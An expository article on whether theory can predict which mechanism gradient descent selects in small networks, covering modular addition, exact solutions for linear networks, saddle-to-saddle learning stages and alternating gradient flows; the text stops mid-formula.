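# Predicting which mechanisms gradient descent selects on simple algorithmic tasks

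## What would it mean to predict the mechanism a network learns?

A neural network's mechanism is the internal procedure it learns from training examples for turning inputs into outputs. For almost any set of examples, many mechanisms would give the right answers, and training settles on one of them. The choice matters because mechanisms that agree on the examples can disagree on other inputs. In *Math for AI safety*, an invitation to mathematicians to work on AI, Levine (2026) asks which of these algorithms training selects. Researchers mostly study the question on small networks and simple tasks, such as adding two numbers on a clock face or copying a sequence, because they can then examine the trained network's internals and check which mechanism it learned.

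### Networks, weights and training

A network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It consists of neurons, units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and usually pass it through a nonlinear function. The architecture fixes the number of neurons and how they connect. An architecture therefore defines a set of networks with the same structure but different weights, as *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, and training is a search through that set.

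The search needs a score, called the loss, that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, averaged over the training examples. When the task has a fixed list of possible answers, the network gives each answer a number, a standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities, and the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer. With five possible answers, a network that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of ln 5, about 1.61, and one that puts all its probability on the correct answer has a loss of 0.

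Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient, ∇L, records for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew, and each step moves every weight the other way:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ stands for all the weights together, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take a "network" with one weight w and the loss ½(w − 3)². The gradient is w − 3. Starting from w = 0 with η = 0.1, the weight goes to 0.3, then 0.57, then 0.813, and creeps up towards 3. As the steps shrink to nothing, the sequence becomes a smooth curve, w(t) = 3(1 − e^(−t)). This idealised version is gradient flow, written as a differential equation:

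dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Theorists like gradient flow because they can sometimes solve a differential equation when they could not follow a million separate steps. Real training differs from gradient flow because its steps are finite. Many experiments also use an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, and many add weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights.

Training normally starts from small random weights, whose typical size is called the initialisation scale. This scale can change the kind of learning that takes place. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons is trained to imitate a network of three. They vary a multiplier on the large network's output, which has much the same effect as varying the initialisation scale. With a multiplier of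 0.1, the weights grew a great deal and lined up with the three target neurons. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell. The first kind of training is called the rich regime, in which the network's internal features change substantially, and the second is called the lazy regime, in which the network uses the random features it started with.

### One set of examples, several mechanisms

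Modular addition is addition that wraps round, as hours do on a clock. With modulus p, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For p = 5, adding 3 and 4 gives 2, because 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. Suppose we train a network on 15 of the 25 possible pairs and hold back the other ten.

One mechanism that fits is a lookup table, which stores the 15 answers and returns anything for the other pairs. Another is a rotation, which places the five numbers on a circle, 72 degrees apart, so that the number a sits at 72a degrees. It adds two numbers by turning through the first angle and then the second. For 3 and 4 that is 216 + 288 = 504 degrees, or one full turn plus 144 degrees, which is the position of 2. A network can store a position on the circle as the cosine and sine of its angle, which are called Fourier features. The table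 and the rotation are both right on all 15 training pairs, so the loss on those pairs cannot distinguish between them. Each of the ten missing pairs could receive any of five answers, so 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, different functions match the training data, and only one of them is modular addition.

Real networks can represent both kinds of solution. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained a network with 2,000 hidden neurons on addition with p = 113. The network had 678,000 weights for about 10,200 training pairs, a tenth of which were deliberately given random answers. Without weight decay, it reproduced every training answer but got essentially none of the held-back pairs right. With the same data and architecture but a little weight decay, it reproduced almost all the training answers and got almost all the held-back pairs right.

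Testing a network on held-back pairs can reveal a lookup table, but it does not always identify the mechanism. If the five numbers are spaced 144 degrees apart instead of 72, counting from 0 to 4 and back to 0 goes twice round the circle. Then 3 sits at 72 degrees and 4 at 216, and their total, 288, is where 2 sits. Both spacings compute the same function on all 25 pairs, but they have different frequencies, or numbers of turns round the circle. Trained networks differ in this way too. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on addition with p = 113 from several random starts. One run relied on frequencies 16, 30 and 56, and another on 11, 12 and 18.

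Whether those two runs learned "different mechanisms" depends on the level of detail. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, distinguish the algorithm (the procedure) from the circuit (how the neurons carry it out). They changed how training distributed the learning signal among 256 neurons and found the same Fourier-based algorithm each time, concentrated on the equivalent of about 154 neurons in one case and spread over about 254 in the other. Accuracy on held-back pairs was close, at 99.8 and 97.6 percent, but the spread-out version held up better when the researchers deleted neurons at random. Mechanisms can also be described without circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites early studies that modelled a network as a machine moving among a finite number of states. Simon and colleagues point out that the field has no shared formal definition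 of a mechanistic description. A prediction therefore has to state its level of detail in advance, because otherwise almost any outcome can count as a success at some level.

### Four things a theory might predict

Predictions about the order and timing of learning require the least inspection of the network's internals. They cover whether the loss falls steadily or in sudden drops separated by long plateaus, and which part of the task the network learns first. A theory could predict both correctly without specifying the mechanism inside the network.

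A theory might also predict the features, meaning the internal signals the network builds from its inputs. For modular addition, it might predict only that these signals will be sines and cosines or, much more specifically, that their frequencies will be 16, 30 and 56.

The full circuit includes the features and the way the weights combine them into an answer, and it is possible to know the features without knowing how they are combined. For example, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of adding numbers that both start from points on a circle. One multiplies signals together, while the other averages them and takes an absolute value.

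A prediction can also cover behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind that the training data did not contain. This is probably the prediction that matters most to anyone who has to rely on a network. Modular addition in its usual form tests it poorly, because the held-back pairs are drawn at random from the same small table as the training pairs. A better test for p = 5 would be to train only on the 15 of the 25 pairs whose sum is below 5. Ordinary addition without wrapping also fits all of those pairs, but it would be a shortcut, a mechanism that is right on the training distribution but relies on a regularity that fails outside it. Given 3 and 4, the rotation returns 2, while an ordinary adder capped at the largest available answer returns 4.

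If we had a complete and correct description of a network's circuit, we could in principle predict its behaviour on every input. We can infer much less about the circuit from the behaviour, and correctly predicting when the network learns the task is hardly any evidence about the circuit.

### What counts as a prediction

To make a forward prediction, a theorist derives it from the data, the architecture and the training rule before looking at the trained weights. The theorist may also use the starting weights to try to predict a particular run, since a theory without them can at best predict what is typical. To explain a mechanism after the fact, the theorist starts from a circuit that someone has already found and works out why training would have favoured it.

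Wang and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between the "reverse" question of which circuit a trained network implements and the "forward" question of why training should produce that circuit from the data. They object that an earlier analysis by Jianliang He and colleagues assumes that Fourier waves are relevant by writing the weights in terms of them from the start. Wang and colleagues instead derive the waves from statistics of the training data. But the answer was already in the literature when they began, and a theorist who knows the answer can, in good faith, keep adjusting the approximations until they produce it. This is less of a concern for their second example, XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The same method gave patterns of plus and minus ones, known as the Hadamard basis, instead of sines and cosines, and neurons with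 those patterns did appear during training.

Besides good timing, a fair test needs a rival mechanism that training could have selected and a measurement that distinguishes the rivals. If every network that fits the data had to use rotations, correctly predicting rotations would reveal nothing about training. The runs without weight decay show that memorising was a real alternative. Training loss cannot distinguish a lookup table from a rotation, but accuracy on held-back pairs can. Telling a 72-degree rotation from a 144-degree one requires examining the network's internals, because held-back accuracy cannot distinguish them.

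Finally, the prediction has to beat a baseline guess. In one check with p = 7 and a network of 50 hidden neurons, Wang and colleagues ran their simplified equations from the same starting weights as the real network. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations correctly predicted it for 93 percent of those. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time, because p = 7 has only three distinct frequencies (k and 7 − k count as the same). The equations did much better than that, though on a very small problem. The XOR result looks less impressive by this standard. Hadamard patterns are the textbook counterpart of Fourier waves for XOR, so a mathematician could have guessed them by analogy without any theory of training.

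### How researchers identify a mechanism, and how they get it wrong

All of this assumes that researchers can establish which mechanism the network learned. They inspect the weights, for example by applying a Fourier transform to see whether a few frequencies dominate. They remove components and measure how much accuracy drops. They test unusual inputs on which the candidate mechanisms would give different answers. They also replace an internal signal with its value from another input and check whether the output changes as it should under the candidate mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, sort the methods into two strategies. One is to find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. The other is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for a part of the network that matches it.

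Neither strategy guarantees a single answer. The same team trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on single-bit XOR, small enough that they could list every possibility. They found 85 sub-networks that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations apiece. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms, both fitted perfectly, in 159 placements altogether. Single-bit XOR has only four inputs, so an explanation has few cases to match, and the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once. But it rose steeply with the size of the network, so the problem may not be limited to toy examples.

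An analysis can even find a mechanism where none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that detected "responses" in a dead salmon, collects cases in which standard methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It first suggests a simple test, which is to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and check whether the same finding appears.

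Later work has also overturned some published identifications. Zhong and colleagues had concluded that two network designs learn different algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of networks of these designs and found almost the same internal geometry in both, including in the networks Zhong and colleagues had published. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that networks that differ in low-level detail share one abstract algorithm. Part of the problem is that an identification can be incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) notes that the original account established what the network's nonlinear layer outputs by running every input through it,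 but did not explain how the layer computes those outputs.

Two teams described the same kind of network as running different algorithms for a related task, combining two rearrangements of five objects into one. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. One team had supported its account by intervening on the network's internals. When Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which that account could not be true, the results still seemed to support it. They prefer a stricter check, which turns an explanation into a program that must prove a minimum accuracy for the network faster than trying every input would. Their own account guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained. The intervention-backed account gave no guarantee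 for any of them, although Wu and colleagues allow that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation.

Even on a task with just 14,400 possible inputs, the best available description covered about half of the networks. A prediction about the whole circuit has to match a description that may change with the next analysis. Predictions about a neuron's dominant frequency are much easier to score, since anyone can check them with a Fourier transform.

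## What do exactly solved linear networks predict?

Theorists can solve the training of some networks completely. The best-known case is the linear network, whose neurons apply no nonlinear function. Simon and colleagues list it alongside the harmonic oscillator of physics, as a system simple enough to solve and useful for building intuition. With two layers of weights, written as matrices W₁ and W₂, the output for an input x is

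ŷ = W₂W₁x

The two matrices multiply into a single one, so the second layer adds nothing to what the network can compute. But it changes how the network learns, because how each layer's weights grow depends on the weights in the other layer.

### Splitting a task into modes

The standard solution comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They use the squared error as the loss and assume whitened inputs, meaning that the input components all have the same variance and do not correlate with one another. Gradient flow then depends on the data only through the input-output correlation matrix Σ, which records how strongly each output goes together with each input:

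τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Here t is training time, τ is a time constant that grows as the learning rate shrinks, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The bracketed term is the remaining error. In each equation, the other layer's weights multiply this error, so a network with tiny weights learns slowly even when its error is large.

The next step is a singular value decomposition, which splits Σ into separate modes:

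Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links an input pattern v to an output pattern u, and its singular value s measures how strong the link is in the data. The input patterns are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output patterns.

A later paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), illustrates modes with a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a version with one input per item and seven outputs, all four items grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one unique property (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The strongest mode, with s = √7 ≈ 2.65, captures what the four items have in common. The next, with s = √3 ≈ 1.73, separates animals from plants. Two modes with s = 1 separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

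### Why learning comes in steps

Let b be the strength of one mode in the first layer and c its strength in the second. The network's version of the mode then has strength a = bc, which should end up equal to s. If the weights start out aligned, so that each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer, the modes never interfere with one another and each obeys

τ db/dt = c(s − a)

τ dc/dt = b(s − a)

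The product rule turns these into a single equation for a:

τ da/dt = (b² + c²)(s − a)

The difference b² − c² stays constant during training. If the two layers start equal they remain equal, so b² = c² = a, and the equation becomes

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because s − a is small. In between it is fast, which gives an S-shaped curve. With starting strength a₀, the exact solution is

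a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

and the mode reaches half its final strength at

t½ = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀)

If two modes with s = 4 and s = 1 both start at 0.001, the strong one is half learned at (τ/8) ln 3999, or about 1.04τ, and the weak one at (τ/2) ln 999, or about 3.45τ. By 1.31τ the strong mode has reached 90 percent of its final strength, while the weak one is at about 1 percent. The loss has by then fallen from about 8.5 to just over 0.5, and it changes little until the weak mode's growth becomes noticeable at around 2.4τ.

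Smaller starting weights make the steps sharper because they lengthen the wait before each climb but not the climb itself. With a₀ = 0.000001, the half-learning times increase to 1.90τ for the strong mode and 6.91τ for the weak one, but the climb from 10 to 90 percent takes exactly as long as before (0.55τ and 2.2τ). During each wait, the weights are near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but some direction still lowers the loss.

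The order of learning comes from depth. With a single layer of weights, each mode starts at zero and follows s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so every mode is half learned at 0.69τ, whatever its strength s.

The solution also predicts a kind of temporary mistake that a one-layer network never makes. In the network with the canary and the salmon, multiplying out the modes gives "can fly" a value of 0.25 for the salmon after the network learns the common mode, and 0.5 after it learns the animal-plant mode. The value returns to 0 only when the network learns the mode that separates the two animals.

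### How well the solution describes real training

The derivation assumes that the initial weights already line up with the modes, which random weights do not. In their 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues therefore compared the formula with linear networks trained from small random weights, on 32 inputs that each had 1,000 output features. The curves for individual modes were close to the formula but somewhat delayed, because the modes at first compete for the same hidden neurons. A network with a smooth nonlinear function (tanh) also followed the curves fairly well. Saxe and colleagues caution that this agreement probably depends on the task, and that the formula should become inaccurate once the neurons leave their nearly linear range.

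*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) explains why random starts cause so little trouble. It analyses a network in which one layer starts at zero and the other at small random values of scale ρ. The network's directions turn towards those of the data while the loss is still at its starting value. The loss begins to fall only after a time proportional to ln(1/ρ), and by time k ln(1/ρ) the network has learned every mode stronger than 1/(2k). This is the half-learning formula, derived without assuming alignment. In simulations with 500 input dimensions, the curves approached the predicted ones as ρ shrank. When a very large network has many modes of similar strength, the separate steps merge and learning progresses smoothly from strong modes to weak ones.

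Ordinary training also computes each gradient from a small random sample of examples, which makes it noisy. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) compares this method with plain gradient descent on a task with five modes. With the noise, the network still learned the modes in stages, but each took longer, so noise seems to affect the order of learning less than the exact times.

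### Lazy and rich training

The factor b² + c² in the equation for a sets the speed of learning and explains the difference between the lazy and rich regimes. When the weights start small and balanced, the factor equals 2a, so it grows as the network learns. For the mode with s = 4, it rises from 0.002 to 8. This regime is rich because the weights that carry the mode come almost entirely from training.

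When a wide network starts with large random weights, b and c each stand for a long list of weights, one per hidden neuron, and the weights in both lists can be large while their product a is still close to zero. If b² + c² starts at 100, learning the same mode raises it only to about 100.3. In this regime, called lazy training, the speed is practically constant, the error shrinks exponentially, and modes of any strength are half learned at about 0.007τ. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the right initialisation can also make a narrow network lazy, or keep an infinitely wide one from being lazy.

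The balance between the layers matters too, as Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, show with a network that has a single hidden neuron. Its output is c(w·x), where w is the list of input weights and c is the output weight. They solve its training exactly for any starting direction of w. When both layers learn at the same rate, the quantity δ = c² − |w|² stays fixed throughout, and it determines the path:

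- If δ is large and positive, c is large and hardly changes. The network behaves like ordinary linear regression on w, and training is lazy.
- If δ is zero and the weights are small, w first turns towards the right direction and then grows. Training is rich.
- If δ is large and negative, w is long and slow to turn. The network first adjusts c to do as well as it can with its random starting direction, and turns w only much later. Kunin and colleagues call this delayed rich training.

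They checked the predicted size, direction and amount of feature change against simulated training for a range of δ, and the curves agreed.

Other exact solutions cover networks with many hidden neurons. In 2022, Lukas Braun and colleagues solved the case where the layers start balanced but not aligned with the task, which lets a network begin with knowledge from an earlier task. Clémentine Dominé and colleagues, in *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), allow a fixed imbalance λ between the layers and set the overall scale of the weights separately. For a mode of strength 1, each layer has strength 1 when λ = 0, while the first has about 0.55 and the second about 1.82 when λ = 3.

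Imbalance can affect nonlinear networks differently from linear ones. Kunin and colleagues trained networks of ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. With a small overall scale and a large positive δ, which would make a linear network lazy, these networks learned features quickly. This happened because small first-layer weights need only a small update to change direction, which, unlike in a linear network, changes which inputs activate the neuron. Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, shrinking the initial embedding weights, less than 6 percent of the total, made grokking happen considerably sooner. The linear theory was useful for identifying balance as something to vary, but it would have predicted the wrong regime for the ReLU networks.

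### A single end point

Although lazy and rich training take different paths, both typically bring a linear network with whitened inputs and enough hidden neurons to the minimum of the loss, where W₂W₁ equals Σ. With too few hidden neurons, the network keeps the strongest modes and drops the rest. Saxe and colleagues note that every point of zero gradient other than these minima is a saddle. Initialisation can influence the final function only when the data don't fully determine it. Training may then, for example, favour solutions with small weights.

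For small balanced starting weights, Saxe and colleagues show in the 2018 paper that the hidden layer represents each item by its coordinates along the input patterns v, with each mode scaled by √a. The canary and the salmon therefore have the same hidden representation until the network learns the mode that separates them. The theory determines the distances between these representations but not the role of any particular neuron, because rotating the hidden layer and adjusting the next layer to match gives an equally good solution.

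Such a theory can predict timing and internal geometry, but it can hardly predict a choice between algorithms. It does not even apply to modular addition with a separate input for each number. A linear network scores each possible answer by adding one contribution from the first number to one from the second. Over all pairs, the right answers would have the same total score as the answers that are one too high, so the right answer could not score highest for every pair.

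### Competing pathways

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, get round this by adding gates, which switch parts of a linear network on or off depending on the example. The part that is on for a given example is still linear, but the network as a whole is not. A ReLU neuron is likewise a linear neuron multiplied by a switch, but a ReLU network learns its switches, whereas the theorist sets the gates in advance.

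Each route from input to output, called a pathway, then behaves like a linear network trained only on the examples for which its gates are open. A pathway learns faster when inputs and outputs are strongly correlated on those examples. It also learns faster when it shares weights with many other pathways, since those weights receive a learning signal from all of them.

The consequences show up in a routing task, where a network has M groups of inputs and M groups of outputs and must apply the same input-output rule between any input group and any output group. It could learn a separate middle layer for each of the M² combinations or one that they all share. Both fit the training data perfectly, but only the shared version can handle combinations missing from training. For M = 10, with every combination trained, the equations give the shared middle layer a learning rate 100 times that of a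 separate one, and the outer layers a rate 10 times as high. If both kinds of pathway are present from the start, the shared one reduces the error before the separate ones have grown much. Saxe and colleagues call this competition a neural race.

Here the theory does predict which of two mechanisms training will favour, and the two behave differently on new combinations. In simulations, training reliably favoured the shared solution once the training set covered about 40 percent of the combinations. A test on two sets of images, with rotated inputs and rearranged output labels, gave a similar threshold. The shared solution's advantage also depended on the rich regime. Networks with large initial weights learned the trained combinations just as well but failed on the untrained ones. However, the theorist supplied the gates, which already encoded which input and output groups each example involved.

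### From gates to ReLU networks

*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a ReLU network, which learns its own switches, follows whichever gated network learns fastest among those it can imitate. The paper's simplest test has four training points. The first two coordinates form an XOR problem, in which the label is +1 if the coordinates have opposite signs and −1 if they have the same sign. The third coordinate is +Δ for the points labeled +1 and −Δ for those labeled −1, so for any Δ above zero the network could classify the points from the third coordinate alone.

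They compare two gated networks. One has a pathway for the positive points and another for the negative points, and uses the third coordinate. Its singular value is Δ/2. The other has a separate pathway for each point and uses the XOR pattern as well, with singular value √(1/8 + Δ²/16). Since a larger singular value means faster learning, the two draw level when

Δ/2 = √(1/8 + Δ²/16)

which gives Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. Below that value the XOR solution should win, even though the easier linear one is available.

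Jarvis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 128 hidden neurons for a range of Δ. On both sides of the crossover, the loss curves followed whichever gated network learned faster. The two solutions agree on all four training points but differ at some other points. With Δ = 0.5, the linear solution gives a positive answer at (1, 1, 0.5) because the third coordinate is positive. The other solution gives a negative answer there if each XOR pathway is a ReLU neuron pointing at its own training point.

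This nearly meets the standard for prediction set in the previous section. The calculation uses only the data and the candidate mechanisms, and the predicted mechanism has a real rival with a different loss curve. But the theory was used only to choose between two mechanisms that people had identified by inspecting the problem. If there had been a third, faster mechanism, the only sign of it would have been a mismatch between the predicted and observed loss curves.

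A larger task shows that the fastest mechanism may not be the one a person would design. The network sees an object and one of three contexts, and must list the object's general properties along with those that apply in that context. The gated network that matched the ReLU network had one pathway that was always on and three that were each on in two of the three contexts, with their errors cancelling out. A tidier design would give each context its own group of neurons. Jarvis and colleagues argue that only this gating scheme, with its overlapping pathways, reproduces the ReLU network's loss curve. They prove that removing inputs or outputs from a pathway can only slow its learning, and use a simulation to choose between the last two candidates. With four and five contexts, each specialised pathway was again off in just one context.

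The gates are harder to find when nobody can guess them. A ReLU network always has a matching gated network, because one can copy its switches, but a copy with hundreds of switching patterns explains nothing. Jarvis and colleagues recovered the four pathways of the context task by grouping neurons with similar switching patterns, which requires training the ReLU network first. Adding a second hidden layer also weakened the timing predictions. Across 100 runs, the specialised pathways aligned with the data at different times, so the loss curves varied, but the plateaus and drops after alignment kept the same relative timing.

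## Why do nonlinear networks learn in stages, and what does each stage add?

Linear networks learn one mode at a time, but they cannot do modular addition. Many nonlinear networks show the same staircase in their loss, with long plateaus and sudden drops. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, trace it to something that most architectures have in common, which is that a layer adds up the outputs of many interchangeable units:

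f(x) = v₁φ(x; u₁) + v₂φ(x; u₂) + … + v_H φ(x; u_H)

Here H is the number of units, uᵢ is the input weights of unit i, vᵢ is its output weights, and φ is the function each unit computes. In an ordinary network, a unit is a neuron. In a convolutional network, it is one of the small filters, or kernels, that the network slides over an image. In a transformer, the architecture behind language models, it can be an attention head, which gathers information from other positions in the input sequence. Zhang and colleagues argue that each stage of learning increases the number of units the network effectively uses by one or a few.

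### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Suppose a one-neuron network has trained until its gradient is zero. It does as well as one neuron can, but its loss is still above zero. We can build a two-neuron network that computes exactly the same function. For example, we can copy the neuron and split its output weight between the two copies, so that a weight of 3 becomes 1 and 2. We can also add a neuron whose weights are all zero.

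Zhang and colleagues prove that the wider network's gradient is then also zero. The copied neuron's gradient is proportional to the original's, which was zero. The silent neuron's gradient is zero because its input weights learn only if its output weights are nonzero, and its output weights learn only if its input weights are nonzero. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari found these two constructions in 2000. Zhang and colleagues add more constructions for ReLU and linear units, and extend the idea to kernels and attention heads.

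A point where a narrow network gets stuck reappears as a zero-gradient point in a wider one. There it is usually a saddle, because the extra neuron adds a direction that lowers the loss. Adding more neurons in the same way gives a hierarchy, in which the best solutions with one, two or three neurons are all zero-gradient points of a network with fifty.

Saddles explain the plateaus, but not why training moves from one saddle to the next without passing through solutions that use all fifty units. Zhang and colleagues explain this with invariant manifolds, which are sets of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves. If two neurons have the same weights, they always receive the same gradient and stay identical, so together they compute only what one neuron could. A neuron with zero weights stays at zero, and two ReLU neurons with proportional weights stay proportional. In a linear network,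 a neuron whose weights are a weighted sum of the other neurons' weights also keeps that relation. The effective width is the number of units left after removing this redundancy.

A stage begins with the network near a saddle of effective width h, where it stays until a small disturbance breaks one redundancy. The weights then move along a manifold of effective width h + 1, the loss drops, and training approaches a new zero-gradient point. If h + 1 units are too few for the task, that point is normally another saddle, and the next plateau begins.

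What a network gains with each unit depends on its architecture. A linear network gains one rank, or one more mode. A ReLU network gains a kink, which is a bend in its function, and other architectures gain a kernel or an attention head. Zhang and colleagues trained six kinds of network with 10 or 50 units each. In every case the loss levelled off at a solution that one unit could express, and training ended at a solution with two units.

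### Why training stays close to these paths

The saddles and invariant manifolds provably exist, including in deep networks, but this establishes only that suitable paths exist. Random starting weights never lie exactly on an invariant manifold, so something has to push the network towards one. Zhang and colleagues find two different causes of this push.

In a linear network the cause is the data. While the weights are tiny, they grow exponentially along each mode, at rate s₁ along the strongest and s₂ along the next. Growing from a starting size ε to about 1 along the strongest mode takes a time of (1/s₁) ln(1/ε). In that time the part along the second mode grows only to about

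ε · e^(s₂ ln(1/ε)/s₁) = ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

With ε = 0.001 and s₂/s₁ = 0.25, the remainder is about 0.006. All the neurons then point in almost exactly the same direction, and the network behaves as if it had one neuron. If s₂/s₁ is 0.9, the remainder is about 0.5, so the second mode is half grown by the time the network learns the first, and the two stages overlap. Smaller starting weights don't help much, because ε would have to be about 3 × 10⁻²³ to bring the remainder down to 0.006 at that ratio.

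The second cause is the random start. It operates when a unit's output is quadratic in its input weights, as in linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention that omits the usual step of turning scores into proportions (the softmax). Such a unit grows faster the larger it already is. The simplest equation of this kind is dw/dt = w², with the solution

w(t) = 1/(1/w(0) − t)

If two units start at 0.002 and 0.001, the larger one reaches 1 at t = 499, when the smaller one has only reached about 0.002. With exponential growth, the smaller one would have been at 0.5 when the larger one reached 1. One unit therefore completes its growth while all the others are still close to zero.

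The two causes produce different weights. If the data cause the stages, every neuron takes part in every mode, whereas if the initialization causes them, each stage belongs to a single unit and the unused units stay near zero. Researchers can check this prediction about the circuit by deleting units one at a time. For linear attention, the prediction covers how the computation is divided among heads, but which head takes which share depends on the random initialization.

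Both calculations use simplified equations that are accurate only near a saddle. Zhang and colleagues use heuristic arguments and simulations to link one stage to the next. The link can fail, as it does for tanh neurons. These are nearly linear when their weights are small, so they line up at first as linear neurons do. But two proportional tanh neurons cannot generally be merged into one, so no invariant manifold leads the network to a one-unit saddle. The theory does not predict what they do after the first drop in the loss.

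### Predicting the plateaus

Since the causes differ, the same change should affect the two kinds of network differently. Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulations, using data with three modes of adjustable strength.

| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Almost no effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Mode strengths closer together | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
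| Mode strengths equal | Only the first plateau remains | Plateaus remain |

Extra heads shorten the plateaus because, with more random draws, the largest starting values lie closer together. The simulations matched all of these predictions. Equal mode strengths are the most informative case because they show that the data don't cause every plateau in linear attention.

Larger random starting weights also shortened the plateaus, although the networks still went roughly from simple to complex solutions. A less obvious prediction is that when the weights start large but close to a low-rank manifold, the loss falls at once and plateaus only later. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this pattern and believe nobody had observed it before. When they started the network near a manifold with exactly as many effective units as the task required, the loss fell exponentially with no plateaus, even though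 the network ended with the low-rank weights typical of rich training. An exponential loss curve is therefore not a reliable sign of lazy training.

In a rougher test on real data, linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons learned to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image set. For the linear network, the singular value that governs the second plateau was 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 but 1.38 for 3 and 5, which look more alike. As predicted, the second plateau was longer for 3 and 5. The comparison covers four pairs of digits and is approximate.

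### Alternating gradient flows

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn this picture into a procedure for calculating each stage in a two-layer network. They divide the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still tiny, and active ones. The remaining error r(x) is the correct answer minus the network's current output. Dormant neurons contribute almost nothing to the output, so they don't influence one another, and each responds only to r(x). Its utility measures how well its own output matches that error:

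U = average over x of [neuron's output × r(x)]

The procedure alternates between two steps:

- Each dormant neuron turns towards a direction of higher utility and, more slowly, grows. In the simplest case its size |θ| obeys d|θ|/dt = 2U|θ|, so it reaches size 1 when its running total of 2U over time equals ln(1/starting size). The first neuron to get there becomes active.
- The active neurons jointly reduce the loss until they can reduce it no further. This leaves a new error for the dormant neurons, which keep whatever growth they have built up.

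A stage can add something that the final solution does not contain. Suppose a diagonal linear network, in which each input has its own pair of weights, learns the target y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A third input, x₃, equals 0.8x₁ + 0.8x₂ plus independent noise of variance 0.72. The average product with y is 1 for x₁ and x₂ and 1.6 for x₃. If all weights start at about size α, x₃ becomes active first, at a time of about 0.63 ln(1/α), and the loss falls from 1 to 0.36.

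The remaining error has an average product of only 0.36 with x₁ and with x₂, so the weights on x₁ and x₂ grow more slowly. They become active together at about 1.67 ln(1/α). The loss then falls to zero, and so does the weight on x₃, which the network had used as a shortcut during the plateau. If we halve the values of x₃ by changing its units, its average product with y drops to 0.8. Then x₁ and x₂ become active first, and the network never uses x₃.

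Kunin and colleagues prove that, for diagonal linear networks, the procedure matches gradient flow exactly in the limit as the starting weights shrink to zero. They conjecture that the same holds for ordinary two-layer linear networks, and their simulations support this. They also apply the procedure to modular addition, where it predicts the order in which a network learns its frequencies.

Another of their cases is regression in context. A linear attention network sees N example pairs (x, y) that follow a randomly chosen linear rule, and must predict y for one more x. The procedure predicts that heads become active one at a time, each handling one principal component, a direction along which the inputs vary independently of the others. The components with the largest variance come first. It also gives the factor by which a head multiplies the sum of the products of x and y along its component:

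A = 1/(T + (N + 1)λ)

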